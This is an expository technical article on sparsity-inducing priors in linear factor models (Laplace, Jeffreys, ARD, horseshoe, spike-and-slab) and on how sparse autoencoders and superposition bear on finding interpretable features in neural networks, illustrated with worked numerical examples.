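# Sparsity-inducing priors in linear factor models and interpretable features in neural networks

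## Linear factor models, sparsity and features in neural networks

A linear factor model explains each observation as a weighted sum of hidden quantities, called factors, plus noise. Psychologists have used such models for about a century to explain test scores by underlying abilities, and geneticists fit them to measurements of gene activity. Since 2023, researchers have also fitted a close relative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the numbers that neural networks compute internally. In most of these uses, the analyst wants the factors to be meaningful, and often chooses a sparsity-inducing prior for this purpose. Such a prior is an assumption, made before looking at the data, that most of the numbers involved are zero or close to it. This assumption may or may not make the factors meaningful.

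### The model

In symbols, the model is

$$x = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $x$ holds the $D$ numbers observed for one case, and $z$ holds its $K$ factors. The entries of the $D \times K$ matrix $W$ are the loadings, which say how strongly each factor affects each observed variable. The mean $\mu$ and the matrix $W$ stay fixed across cases, while $z$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are new each time. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use gene expression as their running example: $x$ lists the activity of many genes in one cell, and the factors stand for biological processes. A toy version with four genes and two processes might have

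$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\\3\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 3 in the bottom row means that one unit of the second process raises gene four by 3. A cell that runs only the first process, at strength 1, has $z = (1, 0)$ and would give the readings $(7, 6, 3, 3)$ without noise.

Nobody observes $z$, so the analyst has to infer it. The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ says how probable the readings are for given factors, the prior $p(z)$ says which factor values are plausible before any readings arrive, and Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, $p(z \mid x) \propto p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$. The MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the $z$ at which the posterior density peaks. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, finding it means minimising

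$$\frac{\lVert x-\mu-Wz\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(z).$$

The first term measures misfit, and the second is a penalty from the prior. A Gaussian prior penalises the squares of the factors. A Laplace prior, with density proportional to $\exp(-b|z_k|)$ for each factor, penalises their absolute values. MAP estimation with a Laplace prior is therefore equivalent to L1 regularisation, as *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani, 2012) explains.

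Suppose the noise variance in the toy cell is 1 and gene four reads 3.1 instead of 3. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is about $(0.83, 0.03)$. The prior pulls the first factor below its true value of 1, and the second process appears slightly on. Under a Laplace prior with $b = 1$, the estimate is $(0.8, 0)$. A biologist could conclude that the second process is off only from the Laplace estimate.

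Several techniques that have separate names and histories use this equation with different choices of prior and noise. *Entangled Models* (Jiang, 2020) tabulates the first three rows below in this way, and sparse coding fits the same scheme.

| Model | Prior on the factors | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian, same variance for every variable |
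| Factor analysis | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian, separate variance for each variable |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent and non-Gaussian | None in the basic version |
| Sparse coding | Peaked at zero with heavy tails, or with a point mass at zero | Usually Gaussian |

Basic ICA has exactly as many factors as observed variables, whereas sparse coding is often overcomplete, meaning that it has more factors than variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) conclude in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the only fundamental difference between ICA and factor analysis is ICA's non-Gaussian prior.

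### Sparse loadings and sparse factors

The term "sparse factor model" can refer to a model with sparse loadings or one with sparse factors. If the loadings are sparse, most entries of $W$ are zero, so each factor affects only a few observed variables. If the factors are sparse, most entries of $z$ are zero, so each observation draws on only a few factors.

Sparse loadings are the older idea in statistics. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1947 that a scientifically meaningful structure should show a sparse pattern of loadings. In *Bayesian group factor analysis with structured sparsity*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2014) describe sparse loadings as clusters of co-regulated genes, where one gene may belong to several clusters. The toy matrix above is of this kind. Mohamed and colleagues explain that sparse factors suit data that many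 factors could explain, but where only a subset of them explains any one observation and that subset changes from one observation to the next. For example, each photograph shows very few of all the objects that a photograph could show.

Sparse loadings don't imply sparse factors, or vice versa. If every cell ran both processes all the time, the toy model would have sparse loadings and dense factors. If $W$ had no zeros and each cell ran only one process, the loadings would be dense and the factors sparse. SAEs have sparse factors. Their usual training objective, as given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the L1 norm of $z$, with no term that encourages zeros in $W$.

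Experience in genetics carries over only partly to neural networks. A geneticist interprets a factor by looking up the genes that load on it, which have names and known functions. The coordinates of a neural network's internal vectors have neither, so someone interpreting an SAE factor has to collect inputs on which the factor is large and guess what they share.

### The rotation problem

A more basic problem with a Gaussian prior is that the data cannot distinguish the factors from a rotated version of them. For any rotation matrix $R$, with $R^\top R = I$, replacing $W$ by $WR^\top$ and $z$ by $Rz$ leaves the product unchanged, because $WR^\top Rz = Wz$. It also leaves the prior unchanged, because the standard Gaussian density depends only on the length of $z$, which a rotation preserves. The two versions therefore give every possible data set the same likelihood, and collecting more data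 cannot separate them. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument for the square case. A Gaussian distribution with known means is fully determined by its covariances, and $n$ variables have only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances, too few to determine the $n^2$ entries of $W$.

Rotating the toy model by 45 degrees turns its loadings into

$$WR^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.41&1.41\\0.71&0.71\\-0.71&0.71\\-2.12&2.12\end{pmatrix}.$$

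Each factor now affects all four genes. The two groups apparent in the original matrix are no longer visible, yet both matrices fit the data equally well. *Inferring Covariance Structure from Multiple Data Sources via Subspace Factor Analysis* (2023) points out that rotation does not affect an estimate of the covariance, but becomes a problem when someone wants interpretable factors.

To remove the ambiguity, the modeller needs an assumption that rotation would violate. According to Moran and Aragam, such assumptions usually concern either the loadings or the distribution of the factors. Varimax, a classical method, uses the loadings. It searches the equivalent loading matrices for the one whose squared loadings vary most, which tends to be sparse. A sparse prior on $z$ is an assumption about the distribution of the factors. The literatures on these two approaches have had surprisingly little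 contact. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Models with Mass-Nonlocal Factor Scores* (2024) presents identification through the factor scores as new, to its authors' knowledge, although ICA had already relied on the distribution of the factors for decades.

An example with two factors shows how a sparse prior helps. Suppose that each observation uses exactly one factor at size 1, so that $z$ is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Its L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same observations have factors $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, with an L1 norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Their Euclidean length is still 1, so a Gaussian prior gives them the same density as before. Under a Laplace prior with rate $b$, the rotation lowers the log density of each observation's factors by $0.41b$. With $b = 1$ and a hundred observations, the joint density is about $e^{41}$ times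 higher on the original axes. For a general angle $\theta$, the L1 norm is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the factors or flips their signs.

The argument depends on the observations using one factor at a time. If both factors are instead always on, each independently $+1$ or $-1$, the L1 norm on the true axes is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts every observation on an axis, for instance at $(0, 1.41)$, with an L1 norm of 1.41. The Laplace prior then favours the wrong axes as strongly as it favoured the true axes before. The factors are independent and non-Gaussian, so by ICA theory the data determine the true axes, but the prior describes the factors incorrectly. An L1 penalty finds the axes on which the data look sparse, and these are the generating axes only if the generating factors were sparse.

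### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes a piece of text or an image in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word) or image patch, each layer computes a vector called its activation, and in many layers the coordinates of that vector are the neurons. Researchers would like to read the activation as a list of properties, called features, that the network has detected in its input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted is slightly circular. They also remarked that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. The second pair is a 45-degree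 rotation of the first, so the intuition that one set of axes is the real one needs the same kind of support here as in the gene example.

The working hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. This is the linear factor model with activations as $x$ and feature directions as the columns of $W$. In this setting, $W$ is called the dictionary and its columns are called atoms.

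Factor models are useful here because features do not each have their own neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is possible because a space of $D$ dimensions has at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions but can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together, but this seldom happens if features are rare.

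*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, each present independently with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and $-1$ that only the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. At $p = 0.05$ this happens once in 400 inputs on average, and a simple nonlinear readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

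Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such codes. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers set the sparsity of the features themselves, and they said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

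Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. A rotation would recover these features. Under superposition, no rotation can recover all the features because there are more of them than dimensions. PCA, factor analysis and conventional ICA can't find them all either, since they return at most one direction per dimension. This limitation explains the interest in SAEs, which learn an overcomplete dictionary and a sparse code for each activation.

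### The hope, and what would count as evidence

Researchers who factor a network's activations into sparse components hope that these components are the network's features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue for this in three steps in *From superposition to sparse codes*. First, trained networks represent the variables underlying their data up to a linear map. Second, sparse coding can undo that map if the variables are sparse. Third, because the true variables are unknown, measures of interpretability are used to show whether it worked. To support the first step, they compared an image model's activations for pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

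The factor model requires this kind of additivity, but dense factors would produce it equally well. There is also a gap between the first two steps, because the theorem behind the linear map assumes as many underlying variables as dimensions. Shi and colleagues report this restriction, which excludes superposition, the case for which sparse coding is supposed to be needed. Some features also may not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry.

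Evidence for the hope has to cover four properties that discussions of SAEs easily run together.

The factors should be sparse, meaning that a few of them reconstruct each activation well. Because the factor model is trained to achieve this, finding sparse factors is only weak evidence about the network. Failing to find them would be more informative, since an activation that needs hundreds of active factors fits a sparse linear model poorly.

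The features should be unique, meaning that the data determine them up to relabelling and rescaling, so a second run finds them again. Sparsity alone does not guarantee this. For example, Zhao points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A unique answer can also be wrong, as the L1 penalty's was for the factors that were always on.

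A factor is readable if a person can state its meaning well enough to predict when it will be active. A real feature could fail this test. For example, Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures, relies on a chemical pattern that nobody yet understands. Meaningless directions can also pass a lax version of the test. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons.

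Finally, the factors should be useful, meaning that knowing them lets someone detect, predict or change what the network does, ideally better than a simpler method would. A factor can be readable but help little with these tasks. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers found single neurons that detect French text and switched one off. Prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

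## How Laplace, Jeffreys and spike-and-slab priors produce zeros

In the toy cell, a Laplace prior put the second process at exactly zero, while a Gaussian prior left it at 0.03. A single unknown number is enough to see why. Call it $\beta$, and suppose there is one noisy observation of it:

$$y=\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1).$$

$\beta$ can stand for a factor when the loadings are known, or for a loading when the factors are known. A problem with many unknowns splits into separate problems of this form when the columns of the known matrix are perpendicular and have length 1. The observations 1.5, 3 and 10 make a good test because, if $\beta$ is zero, noise alone reaches 1.5 in absolute value about 13% of the time, 3 about once in 370 tries, and 10 practically never.

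With a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau$, the MAP estimate is $y\tau/(\tau+1)$. For $\tau=1$ this halves every observation, giving 0.75, 1.5 and 5. The estimate is zero only when $y$ is zero, and the largest observation shrinks the most even though it least needs correcting. A small $\tau$ for coefficients that are only noise and a large $\tau$ for the real ones would work better. Since we don't know in advance which are which, we can treat $\tau$ as unknown too and give it a prior. Every sparse prior in this section is a Gaussian with a random variance, and they differ only in the distribution of $\tau$.

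### The Laplace prior and soft thresholding

Give $\tau$ an exponential prior with mean $2/b^2$. Averaging the Gaussian over $\tau$ yields the Laplace density:

$$p(\beta)=\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-\beta^2/2\tau}}{\sqrt{2\pi\tau}}\;\frac{b^2}{2}e^{-b^2\tau/2}\,d\tau=\frac b2\,e^{-b|\beta|}.$$

This can also be shown with characteristic functions, without evaluating the integral. Given $\tau$, the characteristic function of $\beta$ is $e^{-\omega^2\tau/2}$. Averaging this over the exponential distribution of $\tau$ gives $b^2/(b^2+\omega^2)$, the characteristic function of the Laplace distribution.

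The MAP estimate minimises $\tfrac12(y-\beta)^2+b|\beta|$. For positive $\beta$ the slope of this cost is $\beta-y+b$, which vanishes at $\beta=y-b$. That point is positive only if $y>b$. The negative side mirrors this, and when $|y|\le b$ the cost rises in both directions from zero. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat\beta=\operatorname{sign}(y)\,\max(|y|-b,\,0),$$

a rule with the name soft thresholding. With $b=1$, the observations 1.5, 3 and 10 give 0.5, 2 and 9. The zeros come from the kink in $|\beta|$. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so even a tiny $y$ moves the estimate away from it. The absolute value has slope $b$ right up to zero, and the data have to overcome that slope first.

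Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from every coefficient that survives. Setting an observation of 1.5 to zero requires $b\ge1.5$, which also reduces the estimate for an observation of 10 to 8.5 or less, although noise cannot plausibly explain an observation that large. Lee, Caron and colleagues (2010) point out this bias in large coefficients in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors*. They attribute it to the Laplace distribution's inability to express a prior belief that the coefficients differ greatly in size.

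### Figueiredo's parameter-free prior

The rate $b$ also needs a value, which people usually choose by cross-validation, fitting the model with many values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. In *Adaptive Sparseness Using Jeffreys Prior*, Figueiredo (2001) proposed removing this parameter by replacing the exponential prior on $\tau$ with the Jeffreys prior $p(\tau)\propto1/\tau$. This prior expresses ignorance of scale by giving the same weight to variances between 1 and 10 as to those between 10 and 100, or between 0.01 and 0.1.

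Substituting $u=\beta^2/2\tau$ in the integral shows what this does to the coefficient:

$$p(\beta)\propto\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-\beta^2/2\tau}}{\sqrt{2\pi\tau}}\,\frac{d\tau}{\tau}
=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}\,|\beta|}\int_0^\infty u^{-1/2}e^{-u}\,du=\frac1{|\beta|}.$$

The $1/|\beta|$ form comes from the prior on the scale and does not depend on starting with a Gaussian. Lee and colleagues show that a Laplace density, or any other member of the exponential power family, gives the same result when its scale has this prior.

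To find a mode, Figueiredo used expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between averaging over the hidden variances and re-estimating the coefficients. The averaging step needs only the expected value of $1/\tau$ given the current $\beta$. Differentiating $p(\beta)$ under the integral sign gives a formula for it that holds for any prior on $\tau$:

$$E\!\left[\tfrac1\tau\,\middle|\,\beta\right]=-\frac{p'(\beta)}{\beta\,p(\beta)}.$$

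For the Laplace prior this equals $b/|\beta|$, and for the Jeffreys prior it equals $1/\beta^2$. The re-estimation step is then an ordinary Gaussian shrinkage, $\beta\leftarrow y/(1+E[1/\tau\mid\beta])$. The two updates are

$$\text{Laplace: }\ \beta\leftarrow\frac{y|\beta|}{|\beta|+b},\qquad\qquad \text{Jeffreys: }\ \beta\leftarrow\frac{y\beta^2}{\beta^2+1}.$$

Under both the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, a coefficient that shrinks receives a stronger penalty at the next step and shrinks further. Starting from $y=1.5$, the Laplace prior with $b=1$ gives the values 1.5, 0.9, 0.71 and so on, which converge to the soft-thresholded value of 0.5. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.5, 1.04, 0.78, 0.57, 0.36, 0.18 and so on, which converge to zero.

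Setting the Jeffreys update equal to $\beta$ shows where it can stop. Apart from zero, the stopping points solve $\beta^2-y\beta+1=0$, so that

$$\beta=\frac{y\pm\sqrt{y^2-4}}{2}.$$

These roots are real only if $|y|\ge2$. Started at $y$, the algorithm converges to the larger root if the roots are real and to zero otherwise. The three observations give 0, 2.62 and 9.90. At large $y$ the rule subtracts only about $1/y$, which removes nearly all of the Laplace bias. But the estimate is no longer continuous in the data, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as $y$ passes 2. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold is $2\sigma$, so the "parameter-free" prior still has a threshold that the user cannot adjust.

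With many coefficients and a known matrix $H$, the same step is a regression in which each coefficient has its own penalty. Figueiredo rewrote it as

$$\beta\leftarrow U(\sigma^2I+UH^\top HU)^{-1}UH^\top y,\qquad U=\operatorname{diag}(|\beta_1|,|\beta_2|,\ldots),$$

to avoid dividing by coefficients that are heading for zero. Once a coefficient reaches zero it drops out of the linear system, so the steps become cheaper as the solution becomes sparser.

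Figueiredo tested the method on simulated regressions with 20 coefficients, of which 1 to 20 were non-zero, and the average number of non-zero estimates closely followed the true number. He also tested it on kernel classifiers, which score a new case by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cases, so a sparse solution retains only a few training cases. On a benchmark for predicting diabetes, his classifier made 61 errors and retained 6 cases, while a support vector machine, the standard method at the time, made 64 errors and retained 110. These experiments support using the prior to predict well with few terms. Only the simulations, where the true coefficients were known, test whether the method finds the right number of terms, and matching that number does not show that it selected the correct terms.

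### What an infinite density at zero costs

The density $1/|\beta|$ is infinite at zero, and no finite amount of data can cancel this. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is $\tfrac12(y-\beta)^2+\log|\beta|$, which falls to minus infinity as $\beta$ approaches zero. Strictly speaking, the MAP estimate is therefore zero for every observation, including 10. The values 2.62 and 9.90 are local modes, which the algorithm reaches because it starts at $y$.

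The smaller root of the quadratic is the boundary between the two outcomes. For $y=3$ it is 0.38, so a run that starts at 0.5 climbs to 2.62, while one that starts at 0.3 falls to zero. With several perpendicular columns, every coefficient whose observation exceeds 2 has one mode at zero and another away from it. Each coefficient can take either mode regardless of the others, so ten such coefficients have 1,024 combinations of modes. Lee and colleagues warn that finding the best mode is not guaranteed under penalties of this kind. As a partial remedy, they mention starting with a gentler penalty and sharpening it gradually, but this also ends in a local mode.

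Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, had derived the same $1/|\beta|$ prior and rejected this use of it. He pictured the prior for two coefficients as a peak at the origin with "spines" along the axes, where one coefficient is zero. The posterior has a mode wherever the likelihood overlaps a spine, so it often has a great many modes. Tipping concluded that the highest point of the posterior gives very little information about where most of the probability lies.

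The posterior also has a more basic defect. It is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. In the one-coefficient problem, the density near zero is proportional to $e^{-y^2/2}/|\beta|$, whose integral diverges at zero, though very slowly. For $y=3$, the region with $|\beta|>0.1$ contributes about 1.0 to the integral, and each further factor of ten towards zero adds about 0.05. Twenty factors of ten therefore match the contribution from $|\beta|>0.1$, and infinitely many remain. For $y=10$, matching it would take more than $10^{20}$ factors of ten.

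Dixit and Roy (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, proved the general result for regressions of this type. With a prior proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}$ on each precision $\lambda=1/\tau$, they showed that the posterior can be proper only if $-\tfrac12 < a < 0$. Integrating out the precision helps explain this condition, because it leaves a density proportional to $|\beta|^{-(2a+1)}$ on the coefficient. When $a$ is in this range, the density grows more slowly than $1/|\beta|$ near zero, so the area there is finite. The Jeffreys prior has $a=0$, which is exactly on the excluded boundary. Dixit and Roy conclude that the posterior is improper for Figueiredo's model, Tipping's model with its flat priors, and a family of classifiers from 2005.

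Dixit and Roy cite an earlier result that random draws from an improper posterior can look entirely reasonable, so only theoretical analysis can detect the impropriety. The slow divergence above suggests why, since a simulation that starts near 3 would have to get extremely close to zero before the spike affected it.

Figueiredo's benchmark results still hold if his algorithm is read as penalised optimisation with the penalty $\log|\beta|$. But the model gives no valid probability that a given coefficient is zero, which someone interpreting a factor from its non-zero loadings would often like to know.

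Lee and colleagues give the Laplace scale its own inverse-gamma prior, which leads to a density proportional to $(1+|\beta|/b)^{-(a+1)}$. Unlike the Jeffreys prior, this density is finite at zero and integrates to one, and it still has heavy tails. Its EM algorithm applies soft thresholding repeatedly, setting each coefficient's threshold to $(a+1)/(b+|\beta|)$, where $\beta$ is the estimate from the previous round. With $a=b=1$, the three observations give 0, 2.41 and 9.82, close to the Jeffreys results. The starting point now matters only for observations between about 1.83 and 2 in absolute value. This proper prior therefore keeps most of what makes the Jeffreys prior attractive as a thresholding rule, but it has two parameters to choose.

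### Automatic relevance determination and the horseshoe

Tipping uses the same hierarchy, with one variance for each coefficient, but integrates out the coefficients and maximises over the variances, the reverse of what Figueiredo does. This approach is called automatic relevance determination (ARD). It comes from earlier work on neural networks, where a variance that goes to zero switches off an irrelevant input.

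In the one-coefficient problem, integrating out $\beta$ leaves $y\sim N(0,1+\tau)$. The likelihood is highest at $\tau=y^2-1$, or at $\tau=0$ if $|y|\le1$. Inserting this value in the Gaussian formula gives

$$\hat\beta=y-\frac1y\ \text{ if } |y|>1,\qquad \hat\beta=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The estimates for the three observations are now 0.83, 2.67 and 9.90. ARD gives nearly the same estimate as the Jeffreys mode for the large observation, but its estimate for the observation of 1.5 is nonzero because its threshold is 1 instead of 2. When the true coefficient is zero, noise exceeds 1 in absolute value about 32% of the time and exceeds 2 about 5% of the time. The same hierarchical prior therefore produces quite different numbers of zeros, depending on which unknowns the analyst integrates out.

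Tipping's benchmarks used many overlapping kernels instead of perpendicular columns, and the solutions were much sparser than the 32% would suggest. On average, his relevance vector machine retained about 15% as many training cases as a support vector machine in regression, with 14% less error. In classification it retained 17% as many, with 8% more error. Dixit and Roy accept its predictions as valid if the variances are regarded as fixed at their estimated values, but they object to presenting the model as a Bayesian one with flat priors on those variances. Their later paper, *Analyzing Relevance Vector Machines using a single penalty approach* (2021), replaces the separate variances with a single shared one, for which several improper priors lead to proper posteriors. This change removes part of the mechanism that produces the zeros, because a shared variance ties the sizes of all the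 coefficients together and so, as Tipping had already observed, puts less probability on sparse solutions.

The horseshoe prior in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe* (Carvalho, Polson and Scott, 2009) keeps a separate variance $\tau$ for every coefficient. It gives the standard deviation $\sqrt\tau$ a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In the full version, a global scale multiplies all these standard deviations and controls the overall sparsity. The density also rises to infinity at zero, but slowly enough that the area under it is finite, so the prior is proper. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) describes the design as an infinite spike at zero with tails as heavy as integrability allows.

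The name comes from the share of the observation that the prior removes, $\kappa=1/(1+\tau)$. A value of $\kappa$ near 1 means that the coefficient shrinks to almost nothing, and a value near 0 means that it stays almost as observed. Each prior on $\tau$ implies a distribution for $\kappa$, and these distributions explain the behaviour of the estimates:

| Prior | Density of $\kappa$, up to a constant | Near $\kappa=0$ (leave alone) | Near $\kappa=1$ (shrink to zero) |
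|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, $b=1$ | $\kappa^{-2}e^{-(1-\kappa)/2\kappa}$ | Falls to zero | Finite |
| Horseshoe, global scale 1 | $\kappa^{-1/2}(1-\kappa)^{-1/2}$ | Infinite, finite area | Infinite, finite area |
| Jeffreys | $\kappa^{-1}(1-\kappa)^{-1}$ | Infinite area | Infinite area |

The Laplace prior puts almost no weight on leaving a coefficient unshrunk, which is why its estimate is biased at 10. The horseshoe prior is named for its U-shaped density, which puts most of its weight near no shrinkage and complete shrinkage. The Jeffreys density is similar in shape but has infinite area at both ends, and the infinite area at $\kappa=1$ makes the posterior improper.

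The horseshoe has infinite density at zero, which causes the same problem with literal MAP estimation as the Jeffreys prior, so its users usually report posterior means. *Sparse Horseshoe Estimation via Expectation-Maximisation* (2022) develops an EM procedure that does return exact zeros and behaves like a threshold. In *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, Piironen and Vehtari (2017) found that earlier default choices for the global scale favoured more large coefficients than analysts typically expect, and proposed choosing the scale from a guess at the number of non-zero coefficients.

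### Weak sparsity, strong sparsity and the spike-and-slab prior

All the priors so far except the Gaussian can give point estimates that are exactly zero, but none of them assigns positive probability to exact zeros. For example, a draw from a Laplace distribution is non-zero with probability one. In *Flexible mean field variational inference using mixtures of non-overlapping exponential families*, Spence (2020) criticizes sparse PCA with Laplace priors for producing sparse estimates from a generative model that is not sparse.

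The objection matters in practice when an analyst uses more of the posterior than its peak. With $y=0.5$ and a Laplace prior of rate 1, the MAP estimate is 0, but the posterior mean is 0.24 and the posterior probability that $\beta=0$ is zero. Mohamed and colleagues note that Bayesian averaging under such priors often gives values that are nearly zero, which they call weakly sparse. In a strongly sparse solution, most values equal zero. An analyst can read the genes in a factor directly from a strongly sparse solution, but has to pick a cut-off for a weakly sparse one. The cut-off then affects the length of the gene list and perhaps its interpretation.

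A prior can also give a good point estimate but a poor measure of uncertainty. *The horseshoe estimator* (2014) explains that credible sets are realistic only if the posterior narrows around its centre as fast as that centre approaches the truth. Under a Laplace prior, the posterior mode can recover a sparse vector well even though the full posterior poorly indicates which entries are zero.

The spike-and-slab prior builds exact zeros into the model. It allows the variance $\tau$ only two values, 0 with probability $1-\pi$ and $v$ with probability $\pi$:

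$$\beta\sim(1-\pi)\,\delta_0+\pi\,N(0,v),$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero. The point mass is the spike, and the broad Gaussian is the slab. After an observation, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the coefficient belongs to the slab:

$$\frac{P(\beta\ne0\mid y)}{P(\beta=0\mid y)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{y^2}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{1+v}\right).$$

Suppose that one coefficient in ten is non-zero, so $\pi=0.1$, and that the slab variance is 10. At $y=3$ the exponential is about 59.8. Dividing by $\sqrt{11}$ and multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives posterior odds of about 2 to 1, or an inclusion probability of 0.67. At $y=1.5$ the probability is 0.09, below the prior 0.1, because a reading of 1.5 is more likely under noise alone than under the broad slab. At $y=10$ it is practically 1. The probability passes one half at $|y|\approx2.73$, which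 pure noise exceeds about 0.6% of the time.

| Rule | $y=1.5$ | $y=3$ | $y=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior, variance 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Laplace prior, rate 1, MAP | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Jeffreys prior, EM started at $y$ | 0 | 2.62 | 9.90 |
| ARD | 0.83 | 2.67 | 9.90 |
| Spike-and-slab, posterior mean | 0.12 | 1.82 | 9.09 |
| Spike-and-slab, inclusion probability | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The posterior mean in the fifth row is not exactly zero even for an observation of 1.5, because it averages over the possibility that the coefficient belongs to the slab. The strong sparsity is in the inclusion probabilities, which give the posterior probability that a coefficient is non-zero. The Jeffreys posterior could not provide this. The inclusion probabilities depend on $\pi$ and $v$. If half of all coefficients were non-zero, the same observation of 3 would have an inclusion probability of 0.95.

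When a problem does not split into separate coefficients, an exact answer under a spike-and-slab prior requires a calculation for each pattern of zeros. $K$ coefficients have $2^K$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred loadings. Spence makes the same point for genetic data, where correlations between positions in the genome make the computation needed for an exact answer grow exponentially with the number of positions.

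The horseshoe is used partly as an approximation to the spike-and-slab prior that takes less computation. Carvalho and colleagues report in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (2010) that its estimates correspond closely to those from averaging over a model with a point mass at zero. Piironen and Vehtari liken the original horseshoe to a spike-and-slab prior with an infinitely wide slab, and they introduce a version whose slab has finite width. Both versions are weakly sparse, so they approximate the size of the spike-and-slab estimates but don't give a probability that a coefficient is zero.

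### From one coefficient to a factor model

In a factor model, the loadings and the factors are both unknown, so an algorithm alternates between updating each. In *Sparse probabilistic projections*, Archambeau and Bach (2008) give the factors a Gaussian prior and make each loading Gaussian with its own random variance. Given the current loadings, the factors have a Gaussian posterior with an explicit formula. Given the factors, updating the loadings of one observed variable is a regression on the factors, with a penalty $E[1/\tau]$ for each loading. This is the earlier single-coefficient shrinkage step, repeated for every observed variable.

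Archambeau and Bach put a gamma distribution on the variance of each loading. With shape 1, the gamma is an exponential distribution and the loading has a Laplace prior. With shape $\tfrac12$ or less, the density of the loading becomes infinite at zero but remains integrable. As the shape and rate both go to zero, the loading's prior approaches the Jeffreys prior. An analyst can therefore tune the sparsity between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, which ARD does not allow. Archambeau and Bach considered this control important for interpretation.

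To test the approach, they generated ten-dimensional data from four sparse directions, each with four non-zero entries, added noise, and measured how well each method recovered the noiseless data. With 100 observations and Gaussian factors, the mean squared error was 39.9 for their ARD version and 40.8 for their gamma version. Three earlier sparse PCA methods had errors between 42.2 and 50.8. With 400 observations, the error fell to 35.5 for both of their versions, compared with 39.8 for the best competing method. Results were similar when the factors had a uniform or Laplace distribution, which doesn't match the model's assumption.

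The two priors differ much less from each other than from the earlier methods, so the choice between them hardly mattered for denoising. Archambeau and Bach chose denoising because of unresolved questions about identifiability, although they also wrote that sparse loadings free the model from the rotation problem. Their scores measure how well the methods reconstructed the data, not whether they found the right zeros. A second example, closer to interpretation, used recordings of the power consumption of an encryption device. Ordinary PCA gave some weight to every moment in time, while the version with a Laplace prior singled out a few moments. Archambeau and Bach judged the Laplace result more useful for locating the information leak, but they did not measure the advantage.

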